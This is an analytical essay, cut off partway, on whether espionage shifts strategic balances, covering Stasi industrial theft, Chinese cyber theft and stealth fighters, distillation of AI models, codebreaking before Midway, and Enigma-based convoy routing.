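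This correlation could have arisen even if theft helped no one, because the Stasi may have put more spies into sectors that East Germany already expected to improve. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for instruments, factors that changed how much information a sector received but had no other connection with its productivity. The first used the informants already at work in 1970, with each one's share of deliveries and choice of sectors held at 1970 values so that later changes in Stasi priorities could not affect the predicted flow of information to each sector. It gave an estimate of −0.066. The second used the loss of productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or changed jobs, and gave −0.121. It is less convincing because West German investigators could have driven out informants in sectors that were about to advance. Neither estimate differs from the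 main one by more than chance could explain.

They also ran placebo tests on 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen material. If the Stasi had simply collected most in sectors where West Germany was about to slow down, those countries would have appeared to catch up too. Their combined effect was −0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same simplified equation. This supports the main finding but does not settle it, because the margin of error around −0.015 includes −0.038. The better evidence is that more stolen information was associated with faster productivity growth in East Germany and had almost no relation to growth in West Germany.

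### How much productivity the spies added

The journal version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) concludes that without East Germany's industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, as the 2017 figures imply, it would have been about 30 per cent without the espionage.

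The 2017 version put the effect at "6.3 percentage points", which looks about half as large but measures a different quantity, the increase in the ratio of West to East from about 2.89 to 3.07. Expressed as a fall in the ratio of East to West, it is 5.9 per cent, so on a like-for-like basis the estimate more than doubled between the two versions. The effect of one standard deviation of information barely changed, from 6.9 points to the 7.3 that ITIF (2022), an American think tank, reports from the later work. Most of the increase therefore probably came from changes in the simulation of an East Germany without spies. The effect looks real, but its size depends a good deal on how one constructs the counterfactual.

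Most of the material seems to have been of little use. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of the material it received, and its evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". In the 2017 results, a "very valuable" item narrowed the gap roughly 70 to 80 times as much as an average item. The grades were an imperfect guide, because items marked low in value also appeared to help while those marked "valuable" did not.

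Sectors close to the West German level gained most. The estimated effect was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap and −0.032, not statistically distinguishable from zero, in the quarter with the largest. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, since engineers who could nearly make a product themselves could more easily use stolen information about how to make it. They also found that sectors receiving more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that theft displaced domestic research.

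### The quarrel over computers

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who also worked from Stasi files, judged the spying much more harshly. According to *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008), she concluded that it was mostly futile as a way of surpassing the West in science and technology, and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. She argued that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs.

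Electronics and computing are the best test, because the Stasi put most of its effort there. The early results were good. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 machines a year. Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says the method stopped working in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make a one-megabit memory chip.

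Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of that chip in November 1986. Informants delivered related chip technology in May 1988, a sample in June and the technology for the chip itself in September. The Stasi recorded that several deliveries had helped "partly realize" the order. By September, the firm had been waiting almost two years, and it still had to manufacture the chip.

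Even older chips were expensive for East Germany to make. Zatlin (2008), in *Out of Sight*, reports that in 1985 a South Korean company offered 64-kilobit chips for 2.70 to 3.20 East German marks each, while the East German producer charged 5.50 to 6.50. The Koreans agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on the chips, and one negotiator let slip that the aim was to save face before the Politburo. Zatlin concludes that designs stolen from the Japanese company Toshiba did not help East Germany close the technological gap, because its industry could not use them.

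The productivity figures support part of each argument. West German total factor productivity in this sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, so East Germany fell further behind while stealing more than 100,000 items. But Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the theft. Macrakis asked whether East Germany had caught up, while Glitz and Meyersson asked how it would have done without spies. Meyersson told an interviewer that espionage is "a way to keep up", not a way to lead the world.

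Glitz and Meyersson still disagree with Macrakis about what East Germany could have achieved by putting the effort into its own research instead of espionage. In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, a country without spies produces more patents, but those patents have only a small effect on productivity, and their data can't distinguish that effect from zero. If Macrakis is right that dependence on theft did deeper damage to East German science, the simulation overstates the gain from espionage. ITIF (2020) reports that the espionage programme returned more than 500 times its cost, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the cost covers only the spies' budget and leaves out what the factories spent on turning stolen material into products.

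### Why a copier stays behind

Suppose a Western company launches a new chip every three years, and a rival's spies steal the complete design on each launch day. If the rival's factories need four years to reproduce a chip, the rival is always four years behind. If it would have needed eight years without the design, theft has halved the delay, but only better factories can reduce it further. The rival could try to steal unfinished research, but that research may turn out to be a dead end, as the Soviets found with Teller's hydrogen bomb.

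If each chip is harder to copy than the last, taking four years, then five, then six, the copying country falls further behind with every launch, even if its spies never fail. The Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted something like this in 1985. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they reused its part number, but copying newer chips would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they worked together and mastering the production steps. Copying also makes the problem worse when it displaces domestic research, because engineers learn to understand other people's designs partly by making their own. A country with stronger industry than East Germany's, as China had when it began stealing technology by hacking, can copy faster.

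The Soviet record in electronics fits this pattern, though estimates of how far the Soviets trailed the West differ widely. The Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of the chipmaking equipment the Soviets had acquired. Weiss reports that in 1994 Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The American officials were arguing for tighter export controls, which gave them a reason to stress Soviet gains. Sagdeev was also thinking of the most powerful machines, and the Soviet Union never built its own supercomputer. The Soviets may well have narrowed the gap in ordinary chips while remaining far behind in the fastest computers.

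Over the Cold War as a whole, Soviet theft of military technology counts as accelerating, since it gave the Soviet Union better radars and missiles for less money and the United States had to spend more to stay ahead. Calling it decisive would require showing that the Soviet Union would otherwise have dropped out of the arms race years earlier and accepted worse terms, and the reported savings look too small for that. East Germany's industrial theft was marginal to its contest with West Germany. It raised East German productivity, but West German industry was still almost three times as productive in 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist the following year.

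## Digital theft since 2000 and whether small gains add up

*Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (Harknett and Smeets, 2020) dates the US government's first public acknowledgement of systematic Chinese data theft to August 2006. Intruders had downloaded up to 20 terabytes from the Pentagon's network for sensitive but unclassified information. One terabyte can hold several hundred million pages of plain text, so a single intrusion could in principle yield far more than Soviet collectors sent home in a decade. In 2011 the security company McAfee described one group that had broken into at least 70 governments and organisations over several years.

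Investigators can often trace a hacking group to China but not to the Chinese government, and some groups may be criminals who sell what they steal. But strong evidence links several of the most active groups to the Chinese army or the Ministry of State Security. The cost of Chinese hacking to Western countries is much less certain, with estimates ranging from a few billion dollars a year to hundreds of billions.

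### The argument that small thefts accumulate

Harknett and Smeets define a cyber operation as a set of coordinated actions against a computer or network with one immediate goal, such as copying a contractor's files. They define a cyber campaign as a series of operations over time that together give a state strategic advantage, meaning a shift in the distribution of power in its favour. For example, hackers might steal parts of a missile defence design from several companies in different countries. No company would lose the whole design, but the hackers' government might be able to skip years of development.

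The argument starts with computer networks, which keep every state in constant contact with its rivals' companies and ministries, almost regardless of distance. Few governments would go to war over stolen files, so a weaker state can steal from a stronger one without facing its armed forces. The victim may not notice the losses for months or years, and may never connect them. The thefts therefore continue, and the gains add up until the balance shifts without any fighting.

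Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett call their version of this argument cyber persistence theory. In a debate edited by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues in *Policy Roundtable*, they compare each theft to a fait accompli, a limited gain that the thief keeps because the victim does not know about it or cannot or will not respond. Since every network has weaknesses and rivals are always looking for them, they conclude that a state must keep acting or lose ground.

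US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation, adopted a similar view in 2018 and called it "persistent engagement". Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, wrote in the introduction to Schneider, Goldman and Warner (2020), *Ten Years In*, that adversaries' activities were "individually inconsequential" but together prepared the way for a decisive advantage if war came.

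### An intelligence contest

In *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, Rovner (2020) argues that competition between states in cyberspace is ordinary spying with new equipment. Rival services steal secrets, protect their own, sabotage each other and prepare sources for use in a war. Rovner considers the United States exceptionally well placed because it has the largest and richest intelligence agencies in the world. He writes that China has tried to turn stolen intellectual property into military strength "with mixed results".

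Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, doubts that China can use most of what it takes. According to Harknett and Smeets, he argues that Western investigators can see huge amounts of data going to Chinese servers but not what happens to it afterwards. Lindsay expected China's compartmentalised bureaucracy and dependence on foreign know-how to hinder its use of the data. He and the political scientist Erik Gartzke also argue that deception is hard to scale up, because owners guard more valuable targets better and each well-guarded target needs its own elaborate trick.

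Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that Chinese hackers have targeted hundreds, if not thousands, of companies, many of them valuable and easy to break into. Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, adds that secrecy used to keep covert work small and that networks have removed this limit. These are good answers to the claim that theft cannot be scaled up, but they leave open Lindsay's doubt about whether stolen information can be used, since a thousand break-ins could still produce very little that a factory can build. Harknett and Smeets concede that a state may run a campaign with strategic intent and fail to gain the advantage it wanted.

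Lindsay also points out that Cyber Command has an interest in describing its work as a new kind of strategic competition, because this helps it win money and authority. That is a reason to check the claim, but it is little help in deciding which scholars to believe, because Harknett and Rovner have both been scholars-in-residence at the command.

### Which thefts add up

Stolen money is the simplest case of small gains adding up. A second stolen million is worth as much as the first, so the total is a fair measure of the gain. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite North Korea, which has hacked banks and stolen money to soften the effect of United Nations sanctions.

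Stolen technical secrets often don't add up like this, because a single missing one may delay the whole project. Suppose a jet engine requires ten difficult techniques, and ten teams working in parallel each need six years to develop one. If a country's hackers steal complete instructions for nine, the country saves a great deal of money, but its engine is still six years away. Even a large haul may contain few useful items, as the Stasi's evaluators found.

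Personal records can be more useful together than apart. For example, someone who has both a list of government employees and a list of hotel guests can look for officials who were in the same city on the same night as a suspected informant.

The strategic balance also depends on what the rival gains. If China steals the knowledge to build a better American-style fighter and the United States steals the knowledge to detect it, the balance may not shift.

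### Stolen fighter designs

The best public test of the dispute is the theft of data on American stealth fighters, which are shaped and coated to be hard to detect on radar. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) cites intrusions by Chinese hackers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, appeared on a runway in late 2010, so the 2011 intrusion came too late to influence the first prototype. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* notes that the design gained several stealthier features from 2011 onward. These changes are consistent with theft, but engineers also change prototypes in response to testing.

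The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that the thefts had not enabled China to catch up. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), they said that much of the knowledge needed to build a modern fighter is tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and never fully write it down. It is also spread among thousands of engineers and workers. Stolen drawings may be out of date or leave out how to make a material.

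Small errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slight variation in the width of its cooling holes, can destroy an engine. Even a perfect part can fail, for instance because it corrodes when it touches the metal next to it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) contrasts this with Imperial Germany, which built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, when weapons were much simpler. The journal's summary puts the paper's conclusion strongly: imitation "no longer saves time or money".

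Their best evidence was China's difficulty building jet engines. China had worked on this type since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, but Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Since then China has made rapid progress. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Chinese-made engines have replaced Russian ones on the J-20 production line. Western sources estimate that China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019. In autumn 2025 the aviation analyst Andreas Rupprecht identified what appeared to be the 300th, and he believes that China had taken delivery of about 500 by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, the American stealth fighter closest to the J-20 in role, and will not get more because production ended long ago.

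The figure of 500 may be too high. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated output in late 2025 at about 120 a year, which would have added only about 100 aircraft by mid-2026. Either production has sped up greatly, or the aircraft Rupprecht identified was not the newest, or the estimate is wrong. But even 400 would be more than twice the F-22 fleet.

Numbers alone don't show that the J-20 is as good as an F-22. In 2022 the American general commanding air forces in the Pacific said the J-20 was nothing "to lose a lot of sleep over". But according to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026, Chinese capabilities pose a greater threat to Western air power than they did in 2020.

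The Gillis were right that imitation takes long experience, and they allowed that some countries might catch up with time. China was not stuck for decades, though their argument could be read as predicting that. It is harder to tell how much of its progress came from theft. China legally bought Russian engines for its early J-20s, which got the aircraft into service while its own engineers kept working. Hackers could not steal the factories and trained workers that China needed to increase output later.

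Harknett and Smeets identify a more specific gain from the theft of data on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter. The theft helped China make its own fighter harder to see on radar from the front, so an enemy has to be closer to detect it. They also quote the political scientist Robert Farley, who accepted in 2019 that China was some 20 years behind the United States in stealth but pointed out that it was ahead of every other country. Farley attributed China's progress to a combination of theft, legal access to foreign technology and heavy state investment.

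Speed of development alone does not show how much espionage contributed. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* observes that China made its nuclear submarines quieter in about half the time the Americans and Soviets had needed, and suggests that espionage may explain it. But a country that starts later also has better computers and machine tools and knows that the problem can be solved, which could also save time. Determining how much of the time saved was due to spying would require a comparison like the one economists made for East German industry.

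Theft can also help a state that never copies anything. Harknett and Smeets suggest that China could use data on American aircraft to design weapons against them, or to overwhelm them with large numbers of cheaper aircraft. Either would require much less skill than building an equivalent fighter, so the Gillis' argument about imitation would not rule it out. The theft also imposed costs on the United States, because Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, had to rewrite some of its software and redesign antennas.

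The theft of aircraft data probably sped up China's development of a stealth fighter. It gave the fighter some better features and may have saved money, but China had the industry and the determination to build one anyway. Nobody has shown that the theft changed the outcome of a war or a settlement.

### Personnel records and telephone networks

In 2014 Chinese hackers stole almost 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles personnel files for the US government, and the government disclosed the theft in 2015. The records included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people and security clearance applications with details of drug use, drinking and debts. Harknett and Smeets note that China could combine these with records stolen from United Airlines, the Marriott hotel group and the health insurer Anthem.

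These records stay useful for years. People cannot change their place of birth or their fingerprints, so a file stolen in 2014 could expose someone who begins undercover work much later. John Costello, an analyst who testified to a congressional commission in 2016, expected China to use the records as a framework for sorting newer intelligence.

There is less evidence of how China has used the stolen records. The *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because China could have compared the embassy's staff with the stolen State Department records and suspected anyone missing from them. The journalist Zach Dorfman reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2020 that, from about 2013, Chinese intelligence had quickly identified undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe. Former officials told him they suspected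 that China had used stolen data. The records taken in 2014 can't explain the earliest of these cases, though they could have helped with later ones. The withdrawal from Beijing is therefore the clearer effect of the theft, and it didn't depend on China searching the files for spies.

In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for China, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telephone companies. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information connected with court-ordered wiretaps, which China could use to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims.

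Call records let a foreign service do traffic analysis on a whole country, and a wiretap list could save a spy from arrest. These are serious losses, but the official statements describe what the hackers could reach and what they took, without identifying an arrest that China avoided or a negotiation in which it did better.

### Copying AI models

A company can copy some of an AI model's abilities without breaking into anything. In a method called distillation, it sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek.

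Anthropic's figures measure how much the companies copied, not how much of its lead Anthropic lost. That loss depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without the answers. All three companies also have capable researchers and can read published work. The accusers have a commercial reason to attribute a rival's progress to copying. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies some time and money, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it saved weeks or many months.

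There has also been more traditional theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models, and had meanwhile founded a company in China. A rival would still have had to build the machines and train a model on them, so the obstacles the Gillis describe apply here too.

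They would matter much less if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers a company obtains by training it. Weights are closer to a finished aircraft than to a blueprint, since anyone with suitable chips and competent engineers can run them. If a company were nine months ahead and a rival stole its newest model, the lead in available models could disappear almost at once. The victim could regain it by releasing a better model, unless the thief had also learned how to make the next one.

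## Codebreaking before the Battle of Midway

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers learned from Japanese naval messages that Japan was about to attack Midway, a small American island base north-west of Hawaii. When the Japanese fleet arrived on 4 June, three American aircraft carriers were waiting for it. Their aircraft destroyed four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost one.

Japan had won almost every battle since its attack on Pearl Harbor six months earlier. But its fleet commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, thought time was short, because American yards had been building 11 carriers and 15 battleships even before the war began. According to Parker's *A Priceless Advantage*, a history written for the US National Security Agency, Yamamoto planned to attack Midway to draw the American carriers out of Pearl Harbor, then destroy them with the help of battleships hidden well behind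 the Japanese carriers. A smaller force would attack the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, at about the same time.

### A codebook and a table of numbers

The Japanese navy's main operational code, which the Americans called JN-25, had two layers. According to Weadon's *The Battle of Midway*, the codebook contained about 45,000 five-digit groups. After looking up the groups, a clerk added a random number from a table to each group. These numbers, called additives, made the same word look different each time.

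Suppose the codebook gives 41736 for "carrier" and the next additive in the table is 85492. The clerk adds them digit by digit without carrying, so that 4 + 8 gives 2 rather than 12, and sends 26128. The receiver, who has the same table, subtracts 85492 digit by digit without borrowing and gets 41736 back.

Clerks weakened the system by using the same parts of the table repeatedly. Suppose another clerk uses 85492 to hide 50913, the group for "depart", and sends 35305. Codebreakers who have worked out that the two messages share an additive can test a guess. If 26128 in the first message hides the common group 41736, the additive must be 85492, and subtracting that from 35305 gives 50913. If they have seen 50913 in other messages, the guess is probably right, and they can strip the same additive from every message that used it. They still have to work out what 50913 means from where it appears.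 Military History Now's *U.S. Navy Codebreakers* (2021) reports that the Americans did this work almost entirely by hand in early 1942.

Before Pearl Harbor, US codebreakers could read only 10 to 15 per cent of the Japanese naval code. In late May 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told Washington that his stations intercepted about 60 per cent of Japanese messages and decoded about 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. This was enough because an operation with more than 200 ships requires many messages, several of which may reveal the same fact. If five messages mention a destination and codebreakers have a one-in-four chance of reading each, they have about a three-in-four chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). This calculation assumes that the chances were independent, but they were not, because a gap in the recovered codebook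 hid the same word in every message.

### From intercepts to an ambush

Commander Joseph Rochefort ran Station Hypo, the codebreaking centre at Pearl Harbor. Centres in Melbourne and Washington also worked on the code. Rochefort often spoke several times a day to Commander Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, over a direct telephone line. They had been friends since they studied Japanese together in Japan.

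Much of the evidence came from routine Japanese messages. On 7 May Hypo translated the agenda of a conference on winning air superiority during a landing, and a day later it correctly linked four carriers with their escorting battleships and cruisers. On 18 May a request for weather reports showed that the carriers would attack from the north-west. On about 25 May Hypo solved the cipher that hid dates, and Rochefort could then predict an attack on the Aleutians on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. Within two or three days the Japanese changed their main cipher, and new messages became almost unreadable.

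The target had been in dispute for weeks. Japanese messages called it AF, which codebreakers in the Philippines had identified as Midway in March. Codebreakers in Hawaii and Melbourne agreed, but the codebreaking office in Washington thought AF was a label used in radio communications rather than a place. Others in Washington suggested Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii. On 15 May naval headquarters sent Nimitz a message, probably written by the war plans chief, Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, that predicted an offensive towards Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji in mid-June.

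Someone at Hypo then suggested a trick in which Midway would announce by uncoded radio message that it was short of fresh water. Jacobsen (2013), in *Navy Cryptology and the Battle of Midway*, an account by a wartime navy codebreaker, thinks the idea probably came from Jasper Holmes. On 22 May Melbourne published a decrypted Japanese report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks. Parker says no direct evidence exists for the American half of this story, but the decrypted Japanese report survives.

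By 16 May, before the water message was sent, Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, had agreed that Midway was the target, and Nimitz had already ordered the carriers *Enterprise* and *Hornet* back from the South Pacific. The message is often described as the way the Americans discovered the target, but it mainly ended the argument in Washington.

Nimitz still faced doubts in Hawaii, where General Delos Emmons, the army commander, warned him to plan for what the Japanese could do, including attacking Oahu, rather than what they seemed to intend. Nimitz told a staff officer to argue against the intelligence at every opportunity, but did not change his plan. Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the force sent to Alaska, received forecasts from the same source but suspected a Japanese deception and kept his main force far from the western Aleutians. The Japanese bombed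 the American base at Dutch Harbor and occupied two Aleutian islands.

On 27 May Nimitz asked Layton for a specific forecast. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009), Layton recalls that much of his answer was speculation. He expected the Japanese carriers to attack on the morning of 4 June on a bearing of 325 degrees from Midway. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) adds that he expected them to be 175 nautical miles away at 6 a.m. Just after 6 a.m. on 4 June, a patrol plane reported aircraft 150 miles out on a bearing of 320 degrees. Layton's estimate was more accurate than the decrypts, which had put the launching point only 50 miles from Midway.

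Nimitz also had to decide whether to risk the carriers. The *Yorktown* had returned damaged from the Battle of the Coral Sea, and according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet's report on Midway, perhaps only two carriers would be fit to fight. New sources described in *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?* (Parshall, 2022) show that Nimitz was willing to send two carriers against as many as five. In the end, the *Yorktown* sailed on 30 May.

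### The battle

*How the Japanese Lost the Battle of Midway* (Wildenberg, 2006) reviews *Shattered Sword*, a history in which Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully reject the popular belief that the Americans won against overwhelming odds. Yamamoto had spread the Japanese fleet so widely that most of it could not join the fight. The figures below are from Cox, except for American aircraft losses, which are from Jacobsen.

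| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Carrier aircraft | 248 | 233 |
| Aircraft on Midway | None | 127 |
| Escorting ships | 20 | 25 |
| Carriers lost | 4 | 1 |
| Other warships lost | 1 heavy cruiser | 1 destroyer |
| Aircraft lost | 248 | 147 |
| Deaths | Over 3,000 | 307 |

Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers, sent 108 aircraft against Midway at dawn and kept about as many in reserve in case American ships appeared. The island's defenders hit almost half of the attackers, and Nagumo began rearming the reserve for a second raid. A scout plane had taken off behind schedule, so he learned of the American ships too late to change plans.

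For more than two hours American aircraft attacked in separate groups and scored no hits. Only six of the 41 torpedo bombers from the American carriers returned. Then, shortly after 10.20, two dive-bomber squadrons from the *Enterprise* and one from the *Yorktown* arrived together by coincidence and crippled three Japanese carriers. The *Enterprise* squadrons had found the carriers by following a Japanese destroyer that was rejoining the fleet after attacking an American submarine. The *Hornet*'s dive-bombers never found the Japanese. Aircraft from the fourth Japanese carrier, the *Hiryu*, crippled the *Yorktown* before American dive-bombers set the *Hiryu* on fire that afternoon.

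### How much the codebreakers contributed

The decrypts gave Nimitz the place, the date, the direction of attack and most of the Japanese order of battle. As a result, the American carriers were north-east of Midway while Yamamoto thought he still had to lure them out. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, said that without codebreaking American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place".

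Codebreaking did not determine when the dive-bombers arrived or cause the Japanese mistakes. Japanese radio analysts had noticed an unusual number of urgent messages from Pearl Harbor, but Yamamoto did not pass this on to Nagumo, perhaps to preserve radio silence. In a war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had ambushed the Japanese carriers much as Nimitz later did, but the umpire ruled the move impossible.

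Keegan stresses how nearly the Americans lost. He writes that with a little less intuition from the leader of the *Enterprise*'s dive-bombers and a little more resolution from Nagumo, the American carriers would have burned instead. In *It Can Be Decisive*, an article in a CIA journal, Elder (2006) replies that chance can sway any battle, but that without the decrypts the Americans would never have had the opportunity to surprise the Japanese.

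Keegan's point about the pilots is stronger than the one about Nagumo. Parshall, Dickson and Tully (2001), in *Doctrine Matters*, calculated that a Japanese carrier needed about 40 minutes to bring up and prepare 21 attack aircraft, and another five to ten minutes to launch them. Nagumo's flagship, *Akagi*, landed fighters at 9.51 and 10.10, which required a clear deck, so there was no time to prepare a strike before bombs hit the ship at 10.25. To launch much earlier, Nagumo would probably have had to leave the aircraft returning from Midway circling overhead, short of fuel. Cox thinks that once the American strikes had taken off, Nagumo could at most have inflicted equal losses.

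The intelligence also made some of the luck more likely. The repeated attacks kept the Japanese carrier decks busy with fighters, and Midway could contribute so many aircraft to them because Nimitz had reinforced it. Nimitz had also used the decrypts to decide where to put submarines.

The codebreaking was decisive for the battle. Without it, the American carriers would probably have been in the South Pacific, leaving Nagumo to face only a weaker air force on Midway, and Japan would probably have won. The Americans also needed luck, but it could not have helped them with their carriers so far away.

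### The war after a Japanese victory

Missing the battle would have hurt the United States less than losing it. If Japan had taken Midway while the American carriers were elsewhere, the United States would have lost an outpost but kept its carriers. It would have been much worse if the carriers had then hurried to Midway's rescue and met the whole Japanese fleet.

If the Americans had lost all three carriers at Midway and Japan none, the United States would have had three left worldwide against Japan's six, by Elder's count. But Influence of History's *The Japanese Carrier Force in WWII (1941-1945)* (2019) reports that by December 1943 the Americans had added seven *Essex*-class fleet carriers and nine light carriers. Without further losses, they would have had ten fleet carriers to Japan's six. Japan had added only two converted light carriers by then. Its next purpose-built fleet carrier,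 *Taiho*, entered service in March 1944 after 32 months' work. The *Essex*, begun less than three months before *Taiho*, took 20 months, according to Whitman.

Japan could have used the intervening year or so to attack New Caledonia, Fiji and Samoa and cut Australia's links with the United States. The American counter-offensive would have begun later and brought heavier losses. Cox argues that President Roosevelt would also have struggled to keep to his policy of defeating Germany first, which is plausible. Cox also imagines Germany gaining time to build an atomic bomb, or the Soviet Union overrunning western Europe, but these outcomes would depend on many other events.

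The carriers were the hardest Japanese loss to replace. Elder writes that Japan also lost the bulk of its trained pilots, but Cox, drawing on later research, counts only 110 lost. Most of the pilots who had attacked Pearl Harbor survived Midway and died in the fighting around the Solomon Islands later that year.

The codebreaking before Midway sped up Japan's defeat but did not decide the war. It would have been decisive only if it had prevented the negotiated peace that Japan wanted. But the United States had not sought terms after its defeats at Pearl Harbor and in the Philippines, and losing three carriers at Midway would have given it little reason to do so, since many more were on the way.

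### The *Chicago Tribune* leak

The Americans nearly gave away that they had broken the Japanese code. On 31 May Nimitz sent the task force commanders a final list of the Japanese forces on a channel that almost every ship could read, including a transport bringing home survivors of the *Lexington*, a carrier lost in the Coral Sea. An officer on the transport apparently showed the list to Stanley Johnston, a reporter for the *Chicago Tribune*. On 7 June the *Tribune* and newspapers in Washington and New York published it almost word for word, and the Washington paper announced in its headline that the United States had known all about the Japanese fleet.

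The navy sought a prosecution, although a trial risked drawing more attention to the story. In August the British naval delegation in Washington warned King that prosecuting would further endanger the source. A grand jury cleared the newspaper soon afterwards.

Parker says it is still uncertain whether the Japanese realised that the Americans had broken their code. Japan replaced its main cipher on 15 August, after only about two months, and changed its radio call signs in October. The navy's codebreakers in Washington were sure the article was responsible. But Japan had also changed the cipher in late May, before the article appeared, so the August change may have been an ordinary precaution. The new systems threatened the supply of current intelligence, but the codebreakers recovered, and their decrypts later guided American submarines to Japanese ships.

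## Codebreaking against shipping in the Atlantic and the Pacific

Codebreakers in the campaigns over merchant shipping had to supply positions day after day for years, and no single message mattered very much, whereas at Midway they had to be right about one battle. The Allies used decrypts to steer convoys away from German submarines in the Atlantic, and the Americans used them to steer their own submarines towards Japanese convoys in the Pacific.

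A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together under the protection of warships (escorts). German submarines, or U-boats, searched for convoys by spreading out in a line across their likely route. The first U-boat to sight a convoy followed it and reported by radio so that others could gather and attack together as a wolf pack. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed the U-boats from France, which required a great many messages. Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977) explain in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* that a U-boat had to report once it had cleared the Bay of Biscay or the waters between Iceland and the Faeroes. Headquarters then gave it a point to steer for and, a day or two later, orders to join a pack. Patrick Beesly had been deputy head of the British room that tracked U-boats, Kenneth Knowles had run its American counterpart, and Jürgen Rohwer was a historian who had served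 in the German navy.

### How decrypts moved convoys

The German navy enciphered these messages on Enigma, a machine with rotating wheels that changed the letter substitution with each keystroke. The operator chose three wheels from a set of eight and put them in order, which allowed 336 arrangements (8 × 7 × 6). Each wheel could start in any of 26 positions, giving 17,576 combinations (26³) for every arrangement, or about 5.9 million in all. A plugboard and adjustable rings greatly increased this number. The navy changed the settings daily, so codebreakers had to work out new ones each time.

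Bletchley Park worked out Enigma settings by guessing a few words of a message. *Enigma* (Oehlen, 2025), an economist's study of the campaign, gives the example of weather reports that always began with the same phrase. Machines called bombes then ruled out settings that could not have turned the guessed words into the intercepted letters. The British did not break the naval version of Enigma until 1941, when they captured Enigma material from a trawler, two weather ships and the submarine U-110. From June they could read messages in the main naval cipher almost as fast as the Germans sent them.

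Bletchley passed the decrypts to the Admiralty, Britain's naval headquarters, where Commander Rodger Winn's Submarine Tracking Room plotted each U-boat on a chart. When a pack lay across a convoy's path, Winn recommended a new course, a practice called evasive routeing. According to HistoryNet, Winn became so good at this that his superiors routinely approved his recommendations.

Convoy SC.48 shows how decrypted signals guided convoy routing. On 6 October 1941 Dönitz's headquarters ordered several U-boats to a point south-east of Greenland. Bletchley read the signal on the night of the 8th, as the convoy was leaving Canadian waters, and found that the point lay exactly on its route. The Admiralty recommended a course further south, and the US Navy, which was helping to control convoys in the western Atlantic, agreed. On the morning of the 12th Bletchley read further orders, by then two days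 old, which suggested that U-boats were forming a line across the new course. Washington turned the convoy again about two hours after the Admiralty advised doing so.

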